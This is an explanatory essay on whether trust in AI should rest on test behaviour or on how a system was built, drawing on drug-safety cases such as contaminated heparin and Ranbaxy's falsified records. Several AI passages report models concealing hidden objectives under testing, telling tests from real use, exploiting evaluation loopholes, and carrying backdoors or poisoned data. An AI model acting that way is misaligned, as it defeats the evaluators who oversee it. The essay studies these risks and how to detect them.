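# Should Trust in an AI System Depend on How It Was Built?

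## Judging a system by its behaviour and by how it was made

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system can draw on two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what people see the system do in tests and in use. Provenance evidence comes from the record of how its developer made it, including the materials, steps and checks involved. A hospital buying software to read photographs of skin can look up the software's error rate, and it can also ask whose skin appeared in the photographs used to train it.

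Evidence about how a system behaves can conflict with evidence about how it was made. A system may pass every test while its record shows that the developer skipped a safety check, took training material without permission or left the files open to tampering. Makers of drugs, food and ordinary software faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Such a record may be a reason for less confidence in a system that tests well, since a badly made product may be more likely to fail. It may also be grounds for a moral objection, since a person can accept that a product works and still refuse it because of a wrong done in making it. People often confuse these two reasons in conversation. Someone who "does not trust" a chatbot built on pirated books may expect bad answers from it, or may simply not want to reward the company, and evidence for the first attitude does not support the second.

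### How developers make a large model

A large model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Its behaviour comes from an algorithm that adjusts the weights as the network works through examples, not from rules that someone wrote. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. These overlap in practice, and different firms sometimes carry them out.

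Developers and data workers first collect text, images or sound from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a network can learn from. They may introduce flaws by using work without its owners' consent or by gathering too little data from some groups of people. An outsider may also have planted material to make the trained model misbehave, which is known as data poisoning.

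In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has learned a broad range of patterns but is still unrefined. The effect of a bad example is spread across the weights, so a reviewer can't trace it to a line of code. Many developers skip this stage and start from somebody else's base model. Others use distillation, training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In either case, the finished product's provenance includes that of another model, about which the developer may know very little.

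Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, many of them written or labelled by people. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a score called the reward signal strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. The score may come from human judgements of the model's answers, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics. Labellers can make mistakes, or share a prejudice that the model then learns. The reward signal can also strengthen behaviour the developer didn't intend, because it strengthens whatever scores well. In some training runs, developers have mistakenly applied it to the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

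Developers test a system throughout its development. Bengio and colleagues describe them as alternating between post-training and tests until the results meet the specification. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the results less informative to later readers, because a developer who keeps training until a test comes out well has learned less from that test than one who runs it once, on a finished model. Before release, developers may also test for dangerous abilities and publish the findings in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They can also shorten or skip this work, or withhold the results.

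Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools for searching the web, and releases the result as an online service or a downloadable file of weights. Later updates often involve further training. The system people use may therefore differ from the one the developer tested, because the developer or somebody else has changed it.

### Relying on a system and trusting it

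In ordinary English, people can trust other people, bridges and bathroom scales, but philosophers mostly distinguish trust from reliance. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will do a certain thing. Trust involves more. One common distinction, which *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) takes from the philosopher Annette Baier, is that trust can be betrayed while reliance can only be disappointed. For example, a driver may be disappointed when a car won't start, but the car hasn't betrayed the driver.

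Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Patients rely on a physician's training, and they also expect her to act in their interest. One of their examples concerns provenance. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, until a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very probably took her for a competent professional. Durán and Pozzi argue that the patients' attitude would have changed if they had known she never went to medical school. The case bears on both parts of trust. The missing degree was a reason to expect worse treatment, and her lie about it betrayed all her patients, including any she happened to treat well.

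Some philosophers apply this distinction to software and call "trustworthy AI" a confusion, because a program has no goodwill and cannot take responsibility. Others keep the phrase and look for an extra factor that suits AI. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI system as part of the institution that runs it. They require that it be competent at its task, that it respond to the morally important facts of the setting, and that there be public evidence of both. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, would use "trustworthy" to cover the value-laden choices in a system's design and use, which accuracy alone does not capture. On either view, a good test score is not enough to show that a system is trustworthy. But a buyer who only wants to rely on the system can reasonably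 ask why anything beyond its behaviour should count.

### The case for judging by behaviour alone

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives that buyer an argument. He treats an AI system as a tool, a function that always gives the same output for the same input once its random settings are fixed. Trusting it means trusting it with a particular "contract", a stated set of tasks on a stated kind of data. The question is then how likely the system is to fulfil the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate.

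He next ranks four levels of access to a model, from lowest to highest: not knowing that it exists, knowing of it but being able to run it only to a limited extent, being able to run it at will, and also being able to see how it works inside. Shen concludes that being able to run the model at will is "necessary and sufficient" for judging whether to trust it. It is sufficient because someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect whatever behavioural evidence the contract requires. It is necessary, at least for complex systems, because theory alone has a poor record. Programmers test code that they have already read, and drugs must go through randomised trials however good the chemistry looks.

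Shen disputes the belief that people must understand a model's inner workings before they can trust it, but he accepts that how a model was made can be a reason to trust it. Some of his certificates rest on training details alone. For example, if a developer trained an image classifier on rotated pictures, that is a reason to expect it to handle rotated pictures. He also writes that transparency about engineering practices will be crucial where one person uses a system that another controls. The weak point of the behavioural position is that people who can run a model on any input may not have run it on the inputs that matter. A chatbot accepts more possible messages than anyone could try. Shen mentions early medical models that did well on one hospital's patients and that people wrongly expected to do well at the next hospital. He also grants that reaching trust by running a model can take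 "enormous effort".

A second argument for judging a system by its behaviour appeals to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. A politician may have adopted a position on gun control only because of a poll, and the position may still be right. By the same reasoning, the argument goes, how a model was made is irrelevant once we can see how well it performs.

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) shows that textbooks overstate the rule against judging a belief by its origin. If a belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, its origin is a good reason to accept it. Bad origins are less informative. Learning that a belief came from a magic eight-ball removes its apparent support but doesn't show it to be false, since the toy answers yes-or-no questions correctly about half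 the time. Similarly, proof that an AI system was developed carelessly removes a reason to think it sound but doesn't by itself prove it defective. The analogy fails, however, if careless developers produce defective systems at a higher rate than careful ones. In that case, careless development is evidence of a defect, even if most of the systems those developers produce are sound.

How much weight to give an origin depends on what else one knows. *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have since settled the structure. But people who followed the chess computer Deep Blue's advice could not work through the possible games themselves, so their confidence had to rest on what they knew about the program that did. Most AI users are closer to this position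 than to the benzene case.

Some parts of a system's history are also better reasons for distrust than others. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues in AI*, reject the idea that military funding decades ago has "irreparably tainted" today's models. Yet they hold that provenance matters most where trust is at stake, because a handful of companies secretly choose their models' training data and the values those models reflect. The choice of training data directly affects what a chatbot will do, while early research grants have little if any connection with it.

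### Two models with the same test record

The strongest challenge to the behavioural position is that some faults do not show in behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, start from laws and official frameworks that call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that it will not escape human control. These are claims that something is absent. Suppose that one model has a hidden objective and conceals it during testing, while another never had one. Both give the same answers, so nobody can tell them apart from their test records. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the two models would keep giving the same answers.

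Seth and Sankarapu's claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that behavioural testing is often adequate for moderate risks that a tester can break down into parts, such as bias against a demographic group, the limits of a narrow ability, or robustness to specified disturbances. They also accept that it can show a model has an ability, since the examiner can watch the model use it. They see a problem only for severe risks where safety depends on showing that something is absent. Tests and safety arguments work well enough for aviation and medical devices, they argue, because engineers understand comparatively well how those products fail and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions under which the products operate, whereas advanced AI has no such limits yet.

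The argument is logically sound, but it doesn't show how often models behave differently under test. Bengio and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Seth and Sankarapu state what would change their minds, including a period in which evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by behavioural methods alone.

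Seth and Sankarapu propose examining the inside of the model, using simple classifiers trained on its internal activity, experiments that alter parts of the network to see what changes, and comparisons of the model before and after a stage of training. In one study they cite, such classifiers caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but the researchers had access to the model's internals, which outside examiners do not have under present rules. Comparing the model across training stages is close to provenance evidence, since it requires the base model and shows at which step a behaviour arose. Seth and Sankarapu count a developer's documentation among the stand-ins that regulators too easily accept as proof. They have a point, since a company can leave things out of its account of how it built a model, just as a model can behave differently under test.

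### Reliable processes and answerable people

Durán and Pozzi describe computational reliabilism, an approach Durán developed with others that routinely considers how a system was made when judging its reliability. It accepts that nobody can follow the inner workings of a large model, but holds that a person may still be justified in believing the outputs if the process behind them gives scientifically valid results more often than not. Signs of such a process include sound technical work, from data collection, curation and storage to methods of checking, as well as good scientific practice and open debate among experts about the results. High accuracy also counts, but it depends on the assumptions of the methods used to measure it.

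Durán and Pozzi describe difficulties with this approach too. A diagnostic system that is right about nearly everyone still counts as "reliable" after it tells one cancer patient that she is healthy, but it is not obvious that her doctors should keep relying on it as before. Assessors also rarely have every relevant sign, so they can give too much weight to the few they have. This is a real concern with AI, where developers choose what to disclose.

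Koskinen objects on different grounds. Scientists cannot check all of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust one another, and in her view people can properly trust only someone who can answer for their actions. When people cross a bridge, they trust its engineers and builders. Similarly, there used to always be somebody who understood a scientific instrument and could take responsibility for it. Many AI systems have no such person, because even their developers cannot grasp how they reach their results. She argues that evidence of reliability does not solve this problem, because it leaves out responsibility.

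Her argument concerns science and depends on a demanding notion of trust that not everyone shares, but it helps show what a provenance record can offer. No engineer can answer for each calculation inside a large model, but the people who chose the data, instructed the labellers, set the reward signal and decided which tests to run can answer for those decisions. If they kept no record, or will not show it, others cannot hold them accountable for those decisions either.

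### The chance of a hidden defect after a passed test

A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. A hidden defect is a fault that is present in a system but does not show in the tests that someone ran. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a system has a certain defect, and let d be the chance that the test catches the defect if it is there. Assume that a sound system always passes. The chance that a system has the defect even though it passed is then

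p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all systems that are defective and pass the test. The bottom is the share of all systems that pass. If p is 10% and d is 90%, then 100 out of 1,000 systems are defective. The test catches 90 of them, and the other 10 pass along with the 900 sound ones. Of the 910 that pass, 10 are defective, or about 1.1%. The results for the other values are as follows.

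| Chance of a defect before the test (p) | After a pass, d = 90% | After a pass, d = 50% | After a pass, d = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |

Provenance changes p. If careful developers produce the defect one time in a hundred and careless ones one time in ten, then knowing who made the system tells the assessor which row of the table to use. A good test shrinks the difference between the rows from nine percentage points to one, but at every value of d in the table the careless developer's system is still about ten times as likely to be defective. Whether the remaining percentage point matters depends on how much harm the defect would do. It may be negligible in a program that suggests recipes but intolerable in one that controls a power station.

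In the right-hand column, the test cannot detect the defect, so passing it does not change the chance that the system has the defect. Seth and Sankarapu describe this situation for a model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it. Skipping the test has the same effect. All confidence must then come from p, which rests on the record of development or on other evidence, such as inspection of the model's internals.

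At the opposite extreme, when d reaches 100%, the top of the fraction is zero, so the answer is zero for any p below 100%. The test then screens off provenance, meaning that once its result is known, there is nothing more to learn about that defect from how the system was made. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, from 2007, gives the example of a wet pavement. If the sprinkler tends to run at night, the hour is a clue to whether the pavement is slippery, but someone who already knows whether the sprinkler ran learns nothing more from the hour. Yudkowsky applies the idea to experts, observing that a person who knows the arguments fully has "very little left to learn from authority". This depends on knowing the arguments fully. Likewise, provenance adds little after a test that catches nearly every defect, but if the test misses a whole class of faults, provenance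 remains as informative about that class as it was before the test.

The values of 1% and 10% are only illustrations, and for most flaws in AI development p is a matter of judgement. Systems without the defect sometimes fail the test, which makes a pass slightly weaker evidence than the formula implies. Each defect also has its own p and d, so a system can be well tested for bias but hardly tested for a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). Running more tests doesn't help if they all miss the same defects. Ten tests that each catch half of the defects would together miss about one in a thousand if they were independent, but half if they all missed the same ones.

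### Four ways in which a flaw in development can matter

A flaw in how a system was made may predict a hidden defect, and in that case it raises p. There must be a plausible way for the flaw to cause the defect, as when mislabelled scans lead to mistaken diagnoses. The natural response is to test for that particular defect, and a good enough test largely removes the worry.

Something in a system's development may spoil a test by pushing the system to look good on it, so that a good result means less. This happens, for example, when the test questions find their way into the training data. The chance that the test catches a defect, d, then falls while the score stays the same or even improves. A single flaw can also raise p, the chance that the system has a defect, while lowering d. Zanotti and colleagues discuss software for detecting skin cancer, some of which performed significantly worse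 on dark skin. If the training and test pictures both include too few dark-skinned patients, that omission causes the fault and also keeps the test from revealing it. If p rises from 1% to 10% and d falls from 90% to 50%, the chance of a defect after a pass rises from 0.1% to 5.3%, roughly fiftyfold. Repeating the old test would not help, so the assessor needs one that the flaw has not affected.

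A flaw may also be evidence about the developer's other work. A company that left out a check on one model may have left it out on others, and its assurances on matters that outsiders cannot verify deserve less weight. This can be true even when the model itself has passed thorough testing. A patient who learned of Alemi's forgery would have had good reason to doubt everything else she had signed, including any correct prescriptions.

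Finally, a flaw may be grounds for a moral objection, which does not depend on the values of p or d. If a developer took people's work without consent or mistreated the workers who labelled the data, that was wrong even if the product is flawless, and a test cannot refute someone's objection to paying for it. The same fact can also be a reason to expect errors. Labellers who work too fast for too little money may suffer an injustice and may also make more mistakes, but these are separate claims that need separate evidence.

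## Contaminated heparin and the legal rule on badly made drugs

In the winter of 2007–2008, patients in the United States had sudden allergic-type reactions to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Somebody had mixed a cheap substitute into the raw material, and the standard potency test did not detect it. Under US law, a drug made by bad methods counts as "adulterated" even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

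### From pig intestines to Baxter's vials

Doctors have used heparin since the 1930s, most often in heart surgery and kidney dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and much of the raw material comes from China. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the supply chain. Small village workshops processed the intestines into crude heparin. Dealers called consolidators bought it from many workshops, combined it into larger lots, and sold these to plants that refined the heparin into the active ingredient. One such plant, in the city of Changzhou, belonged to Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), a Wisconsin company. SPL supplied Baxter Healthcare, which sold the finished vials and had about half of the US market.

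Several organisations that could have checked this supply chain did not. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation, Baxter began to receive heparin from Changzhou in 2004 but did not audit the plant until 2007, relying until then on another company's assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the plant without inspecting it, partly because officials confused it with another site in their database. China classed the Changzhou site as a chemical plant, so the Chinese drug regulator probably did not oversee it either. All of this was on record before the first patient fell ill and was a reason to trust the heparin less.

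The substitute was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which chemists make by adding sulfate groups to a substance found in animal cartilage. Pew reports that it cost nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin, and one industry insider estimated the profit from the fraud at $1 million to $3 million. Disease had reduced China's pig herds, and the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because when companies tested old samples in 2008, they found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006, a year before that price rise.

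### Why the potency test passed the adulterant

The official test measured how well a sample prevented clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, a scientific review, identifies a "fatal flaw" in this approach, which was the assumption that a contaminated sample would be less potent and so would fail. Heparin diluted with an inactive powder would fail. But OSCS also slows clotting, and it could meet the official standard, as Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016) explain in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*.

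The test therefore had almost no chance of detecting this defect. It may also have been compromised, because an accidental impurity would be unlikely to imitate heparin so well, and whoever chose OSCS probably chose it because it passed. Passing a published test is weaker evidence of a drug's quality when the supplier is trying to beat the test than when the supplier is merely careless.

Unlike heparin, OSCS sets off a reaction in the blood that releases bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* reports that OSCS caused a marked drop in blood pressure in rats and pigs, and that a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the drop.

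Reports of the reactions reached the FDA on 4 January 2008. Investigators at first suspected a medical device, because many of the patients were on dialysis. Five days later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the FDA of a possible link to Baxter's heparin, and on 17 January Baxter recalled nine lots. Outside scientists helped the FDA look for the contaminant, which the agency identified as OSCS on 17 March. Behavioural evidence exposed the fault, but it came from patients, after the official test had failed to detect the contaminant. Investigators then used the record of who supplied whom to work out where to look.

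New tests followed within months. One uses nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows the structure of the molecules in a sample, and a later method can detect OSCS at a concentration of 0.1%. The standards body also replaced the clotting test with measurements of heparin's specific effect on two proteins involved in clotting. A buyer whose heparin passes these tests has little more to learn about OSCS from the supply chain, but the next adulterant could be a different substance. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later chemical analysis, found that the contaminants differed in structure. It also matters where test results come from. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA sent a warning letter to a Chinese laboratory whose business included testing heparin for OSCS.

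### The Changzhou plant and the missing culprit

FDA inspectors spent five days at the Changzhou plant that February, after the reactions had begun (FDA, 2008). In a warning letter that April, the FDA wrote that there was "no assurance" about steps used to process the heparin. The letter also found that the plant used unclean tanks, accepted raw material from unacceptable suppliers and had no way to remove impurities, according to PBS News Hour's *FDA Links Heparin Deaths to Contaminated Chinese Supply* (2008). The company responded that the letter did not reflect the plant's actual state of compliance, according to ABC7 New York.

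The plant's dirty tanks did not produce the OSCS that poisoned the patients. Pew reports that investigators also found OSCS in the crude heparin that consolidators had delivered to the plant, which suggests that somebody added it earlier in the supply chain. The later chemical analysis likewise concluded that people added the contaminants on purpose in the first steps of production. The finding about suppliers therefore bears directly on the contamination, since a plant that controlled its suppliers well might have kept the adulterant out. The tanks are evidence only of how carefully the managers ran the plant in general.

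Nobody has established who added the OSCS, or where. Two consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and one would not let them walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA nevertheless closed both inspections as needing no action. It asked the Chinese authorities to let it carry out a criminal investigation in China, but they refused and denied that the contamination had happened there. Chinese officials also argued that OSCS could not have caused the reactions, because other countries had found it without any rise in reactions. GAO reports that at least ten countries found OSCS in their heparin, and that Germany was the one country besides the United States where reactions rose. Experts attributed the difference partly to the type of heparin that doctors used and how they gave it.

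### Deaths reported and deaths shown to be caused

Published death tolls for the contamination vary widely. In April 2008 an FDA official spoke of 81 deaths related to heparin. BioWorld, a trade publication, later wrote that adulterated heparin "caused 149 deaths" worldwide. These totals are only as reliable as the reports behind them, and a report that a patient died after a dose of heparin does not establish that the heparin was contaminated or that it caused the death.

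The FDA could not link any individual death to contaminated heparin. GAO examined the 94 death reports that the FDA had analysed. FDA reviewers judged that heparin was a "probable or likely" cause in three of them, but they did not know whether the heparin in those three cases contained OSCS. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave the lot number needed to match a patient to a contaminated batch. Many of the patients were also already very ill, and 63 of the 78 reports that listed a medical condition listed more than one.

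There is strong evidence that the contamination injured patients, though the number it killed is unknown. The FDA received reports of 176 adverse events from February 2008, compared with 13 from February 2007 and 7 from February 2009. Publicity may have encouraged some people to report, but the reactions began before the publicity and fell after the recalls, and OSCS causes a similar drop in blood pressure in animals. Still, most people who received contaminated heparin had no reported reaction. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* notes that millions of contaminated doses were probably distributed, but only hundreds of adverse events were reported. A hospital could have used contaminated vials for months and seen nothing wrong, so an uneventful record was weak evidence that its stock was sound.

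### Why a badly made drug counts as adulterated

*Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code lists several ways a drug can be adulterated. Most concern the drug itself. For example, it may contain a filthy or decomposed substance, or be mixed with something that reduces its strength. Heparin cut with OSCS was adulterated in this sense, but a regulator could not show it until somebody knew what to look for.

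Section 351(a)(2)(B), which Congress added in 1962, covers any drug whose manufacturing methods, facilities or controls do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice". Meeting this standard gives assurance that a drug is safe and has the identity, strength, quality and purity it should have. It requires qualified staff, calibrated equipment, suitable raw materials, written procedures and reliable laboratories. "Current" means that the standard rises over time, so equipment that was excellent 20 years ago may now fall short.

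The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains that if a company breaks the CGMP rules, the law deems every drug it makes adulterated, but this does not mean that there is "necessarily something wrong with the drug". The drug may still meet its specifications, and the risk to patients may be minimal. The FDA can ask a court to seize it even without direct evidence of a defect, but it usually advises patients who already take the drug not to stop.

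These two decisions are consistent because they have different consequences. A patient who stops taking a heart drug accepts a known danger to avoid one that may be very small. When the FDA acts against a factory, the decision covers everything the factory will make in future, and the factory can remove the doubt about its drugs by improving its methods.

When the FDA updated its manufacturing rules in 1978, some companies, particularly smaller ones, objected that the changes would not improve drugs and would cost more than they were worth. The FDA recorded these objections in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*. It disagreed with them, though it altered much of the wording in response to comments. The companies had a point, because a rule about methods can treat a missing signature and a broken scale as the same kind of violation. The FDA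 accepted in its explanation that the effect of a violation depends on its nature and on the drug involved, so the legal category "adulterated" is useful but doesn't reliably show how risky a drug is.

Congress strengthened the law in 2012 in ways that address the gaps seen in the heparin case. Good manufacturing practice now expressly includes managing the risks of raw materials. A drug also counts as adulterated if the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection. In 2008, FDA officials believed that a refusal was usually not enough for them to stop a firm's products at the border. Refusing an inspection is now itself a reason to distrust a drug, so a company no longer gains an advantage by hiding a bad record.

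### What a sample of 100 tablets can miss

One reason the FDA gives for regulating manufacturing methods as well as products is that testing usually destroys the tablet. A manufacturer therefore tests only a few, perhaps 100 from a batch of 2 million.

Suppose that 1% of the tablets in such a batch, or 20,000 tablets, are bad. Each tablet picked at random then has a 99% chance of being good, so the chance that 100 of them are all good is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That is how often the test would miss every bad tablet. If only 0.1% of the tablets are bad, the test would miss them all about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

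| Share of tablets that are bad | Bad tablets in a batch of 2 million | Chance that 100 samples miss them all | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 99% | about 30,000 |

The rarer the fault, the more tablets the company must destroy to find it. Good manufacturing practice makes bad tablets rarer before anyone tests them.

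The calculation assumes that bad tablets are spread randomly through the batch and that the test can detect them. If a machine put too little of the drug into every tablet, a few samples would reveal the fault. With heparin, the second assumption was false. Almost any sample from a contaminated lot would have contained the adulterant, but the test would have missed it however many samples the company took.

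### Whether the place of manufacture predicts harm

The argument so far assumes that worse manufacturing leads to worse drugs. In Joon Noh, John Gray and three co-authors looked for evidence of this in their 2025 paper, *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* Generic drugs are copies of a medicine whose patent has expired. The FDA treats copies of the same drug as interchangeable and does not disclose which factory makes them. The researchers traced the factories through a public database of drug labels, then matched drugs that had the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body.

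Their sample contained 2,443 drugs. Of these, 1,284 came from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. *Study finds significantly higher adverse events in generic drugs imported from India* (Thomas, 2025) reports that India made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies and the United States made 81% of those from advanced economies. The researchers counted reports to the FDA of adverse events that led to hospitalisation, disability or death. After adjusting for sales volume and other factors, they found 54% more of these events for the Indian drugs than for the matched American ones, according to an announcement by the Kelley School of Business, where one of the researchers teaches. Older drugs accounted for the whole difference. The researchers attribute this to the very low prices of older generics,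 which tempt manufacturers to save money on ingredients and equipment.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drugmakers, called the study "ill-researched". ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025) lists its objections: reports of adverse events show an association and not a cause, several people may report the same event, and the database does not record how many patients took each drug. The researchers adjusted for sales, which partly answers the last objection.

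In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025), Ball, one of the study's co-authors, replied to the doubts about the data. He argued that errors in the reports should fall at random and so should not produce a strong difference between countries. This is plausible for doctors and patients, who seldom know where a generic drug comes from. It is less certain for manufacturers, who submit many of the reports. If companies in one country report more diligently than those in another, the comparison is biased, and the bias could run in either direction. The study also covers drugs sold between 2009 and 2018 (Bloomberg Law, *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk*, 2025), and factories may have changed since then.

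FDA scientists had earlier tested the drugs themselves and got more reassuring results. *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US* (Fisher, Viehmann and colleagues, 2020) examined 252 samples from 46 manufacturers around the world. The scientists chose products that were hard to make and had a history of complaints or recalls. They measured how much active ingredient each tablet or capsule contained and how well it dissolved, and every sample passed. They concluded that region alone is "not a reliable indicator of quality", and some American generics were slightly less consistent than Indian ones.

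These findings are compatible. Fisher and colleagues measured two properties and did not look for contaminants, whereas reports of adverse events can reflect any manufacturing fault, as well as much that is unrelated to manufacturing. Their test of content used 30 units from each lot, and by the calculation above, a sample of that size would miss a fault affecting 1% of tablets about 74% of the time. Besides checking whether samples passed, the FDA scientists measured how much each manufacturer's tablets varied. Eleven manufacturers fell below a common industrial benchmark for consistency in how their tablets dissolved, and four of those later received FDA warning letters about unreliable data. Manufacturers with better than average consistency went on to report fewer quality problems. These cases are few, but they suggest that facts about a particular manufacturer are a better guide to the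 quality of its drugs than the country it works in.

Gray, who co-wrote the generics study, takes a similar view, stressing that there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States. A country's name is at best a rough stand-in for facts about ingredients, equipment and inspection, and someone who knows those facts about a factory has much less reason to care which country it is in. The 54% figure gives some support to the idea that provenance predicts harm, but it does not show which step in manufacturing is responsible or that any particular Indian drug is unsafe.

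### False records at Ranbaxy

Anyone who judges a drug by its record has to consider whether the record is true. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of about 30 generic drugs from two factories owned by Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker, because the factories had not followed good manufacturing practice. Swaminath (2008) notes in *Faking it* that the FDA's repeated tests had given it no reason to doubt that the drugs were safe and effective. Some people thought the decision harsh or protectionist. Under the 1962 rule, the FDA refused the drugs because of how Ranbaxy had made them, even though they had passed its tests.

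Ranbaxy's problems included false reporting as well as poor methods. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, had exposed the company's practices as a whistleblower. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in total. Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its strength on the shelf. Companies are supposed to run these tests months apart, but Ranbaxy had run some of them on the same day or within a few days of each other and reported other dates.

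A forged record can do more harm than a missing one, because it removes the caution an assessor would have with no record. An assessor who believes it will treat a careless company as a careful one, and may then test its products less. Forgery can also go beyond dates. The Gold Sheet's *'Show' and 'Shadow' Heparin Facilities Targeted in Pair of FDA Warning Letters* reports that the FDA warned one Chinese firm for posing as a supplier of heparin.

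One forgery casts doubt on the rest of a company's reports, as with Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist. Siddiqui (2016), in *U.S. & EU Regulators Urge Indian Drug Companies to Step Up Standards*, quotes a regulator who said that when problems with data appear on the surface, "there is likely a lot going on underneath". A customer may also object morally to paying a company that deceived the authorities, whatever the FDA's laboratory finds in the tablets.

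Records are harder to fake when inspectors arrive without warning. The FDA has usually inspected factories in the United States this way, but has given those in India weeks or months of notice. Ball and his colleagues studied a trial of unannounced inspections in India and found that the odds of the worst rating were about three and a half times as high as in earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. Some factories may have become worse between the two visits, but the simplest explanation is that notice gives managers time to tidy up. The industry alliance points out that the share of inspections of Indian companies that ended in the worst rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024. If most of those inspections were announced, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

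### The cost of refusing a drug

Patients may have to take a drug they have good reason to distrust, because they may have no alternative. In early February 2008 Baxter wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. The FDA already knew the product was injuring people, but worked with Baxter to postpone the recall because a sudden shortage could have endangered patients who needed surgery or dialysis. It advised doctors who had only Baxter's heparin to use the lowest necessary dose, give it slowly and watch the patient closely. Baxter expanded the recall on 29 February, after the other large supplier, APP Pharmaceuticals, confirmed it could make enough for almost the whole country.

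APP's heparin also came mostly from China. Other countries had linked APP's main supplier to contamination, so the FDA investigated that supplier before concluding that APP's American product was clean. A substitute is less of a safeguard if it shares a source with the product it replaces.

The FDA makes similar compromises when it bars a factory's drugs. Its 2008 order against Ranbaxy exempted capsules of ganciclovir, an antiviral drug, because no other company supplied them to the American market. In December 2022 the agency barred imports from a Sun Pharma factory in Halol, India, but exempted 14 of its products subject to conditions. The exempted drugs may be no safer than the ones the FDA turns away, but it accepts them because they are the hardest to replace and patients would be worse off without them.

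Such dilemmas may be more common for the drugs that raise the most doubts. Galdin (2024) found in *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages* that drugs whose production had moved to Asia were 56% more likely to run short than those made in the United States. A regulator that waits for a shortage before looking for another supplier may have to choose between a drug it distrusts and no drug.

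## Melamine in milk, horsemeat in beef, and genetically modified crops

Regulators inspect drug factories mainly to protect patients. Food regulators also want to protect health, but many shoppers care how farmers and factories produce their food for reasons other than safety. The two reasons for distrust, that a product may do harm and that somebody did wrong in making it, therefore occur separately more often with food than with drugs.

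### How melamine passed for protein

Dairies pay for milk partly by its protein content and reject milk with too little. Protein is awkward to measure directly, so laboratories have long measured nitrogen instead, using a method the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl published in 1883. A technician boils the sample in sulphuric acid to turn its nitrogen into an ammonium salt, then measures the ammonia the salt gives off. Milk protein is about 16% nitrogen and ordinary milk contains little nitrogen from other sources, so multiplying the nitrogen by 6.38 gives a good estimate of the protein.

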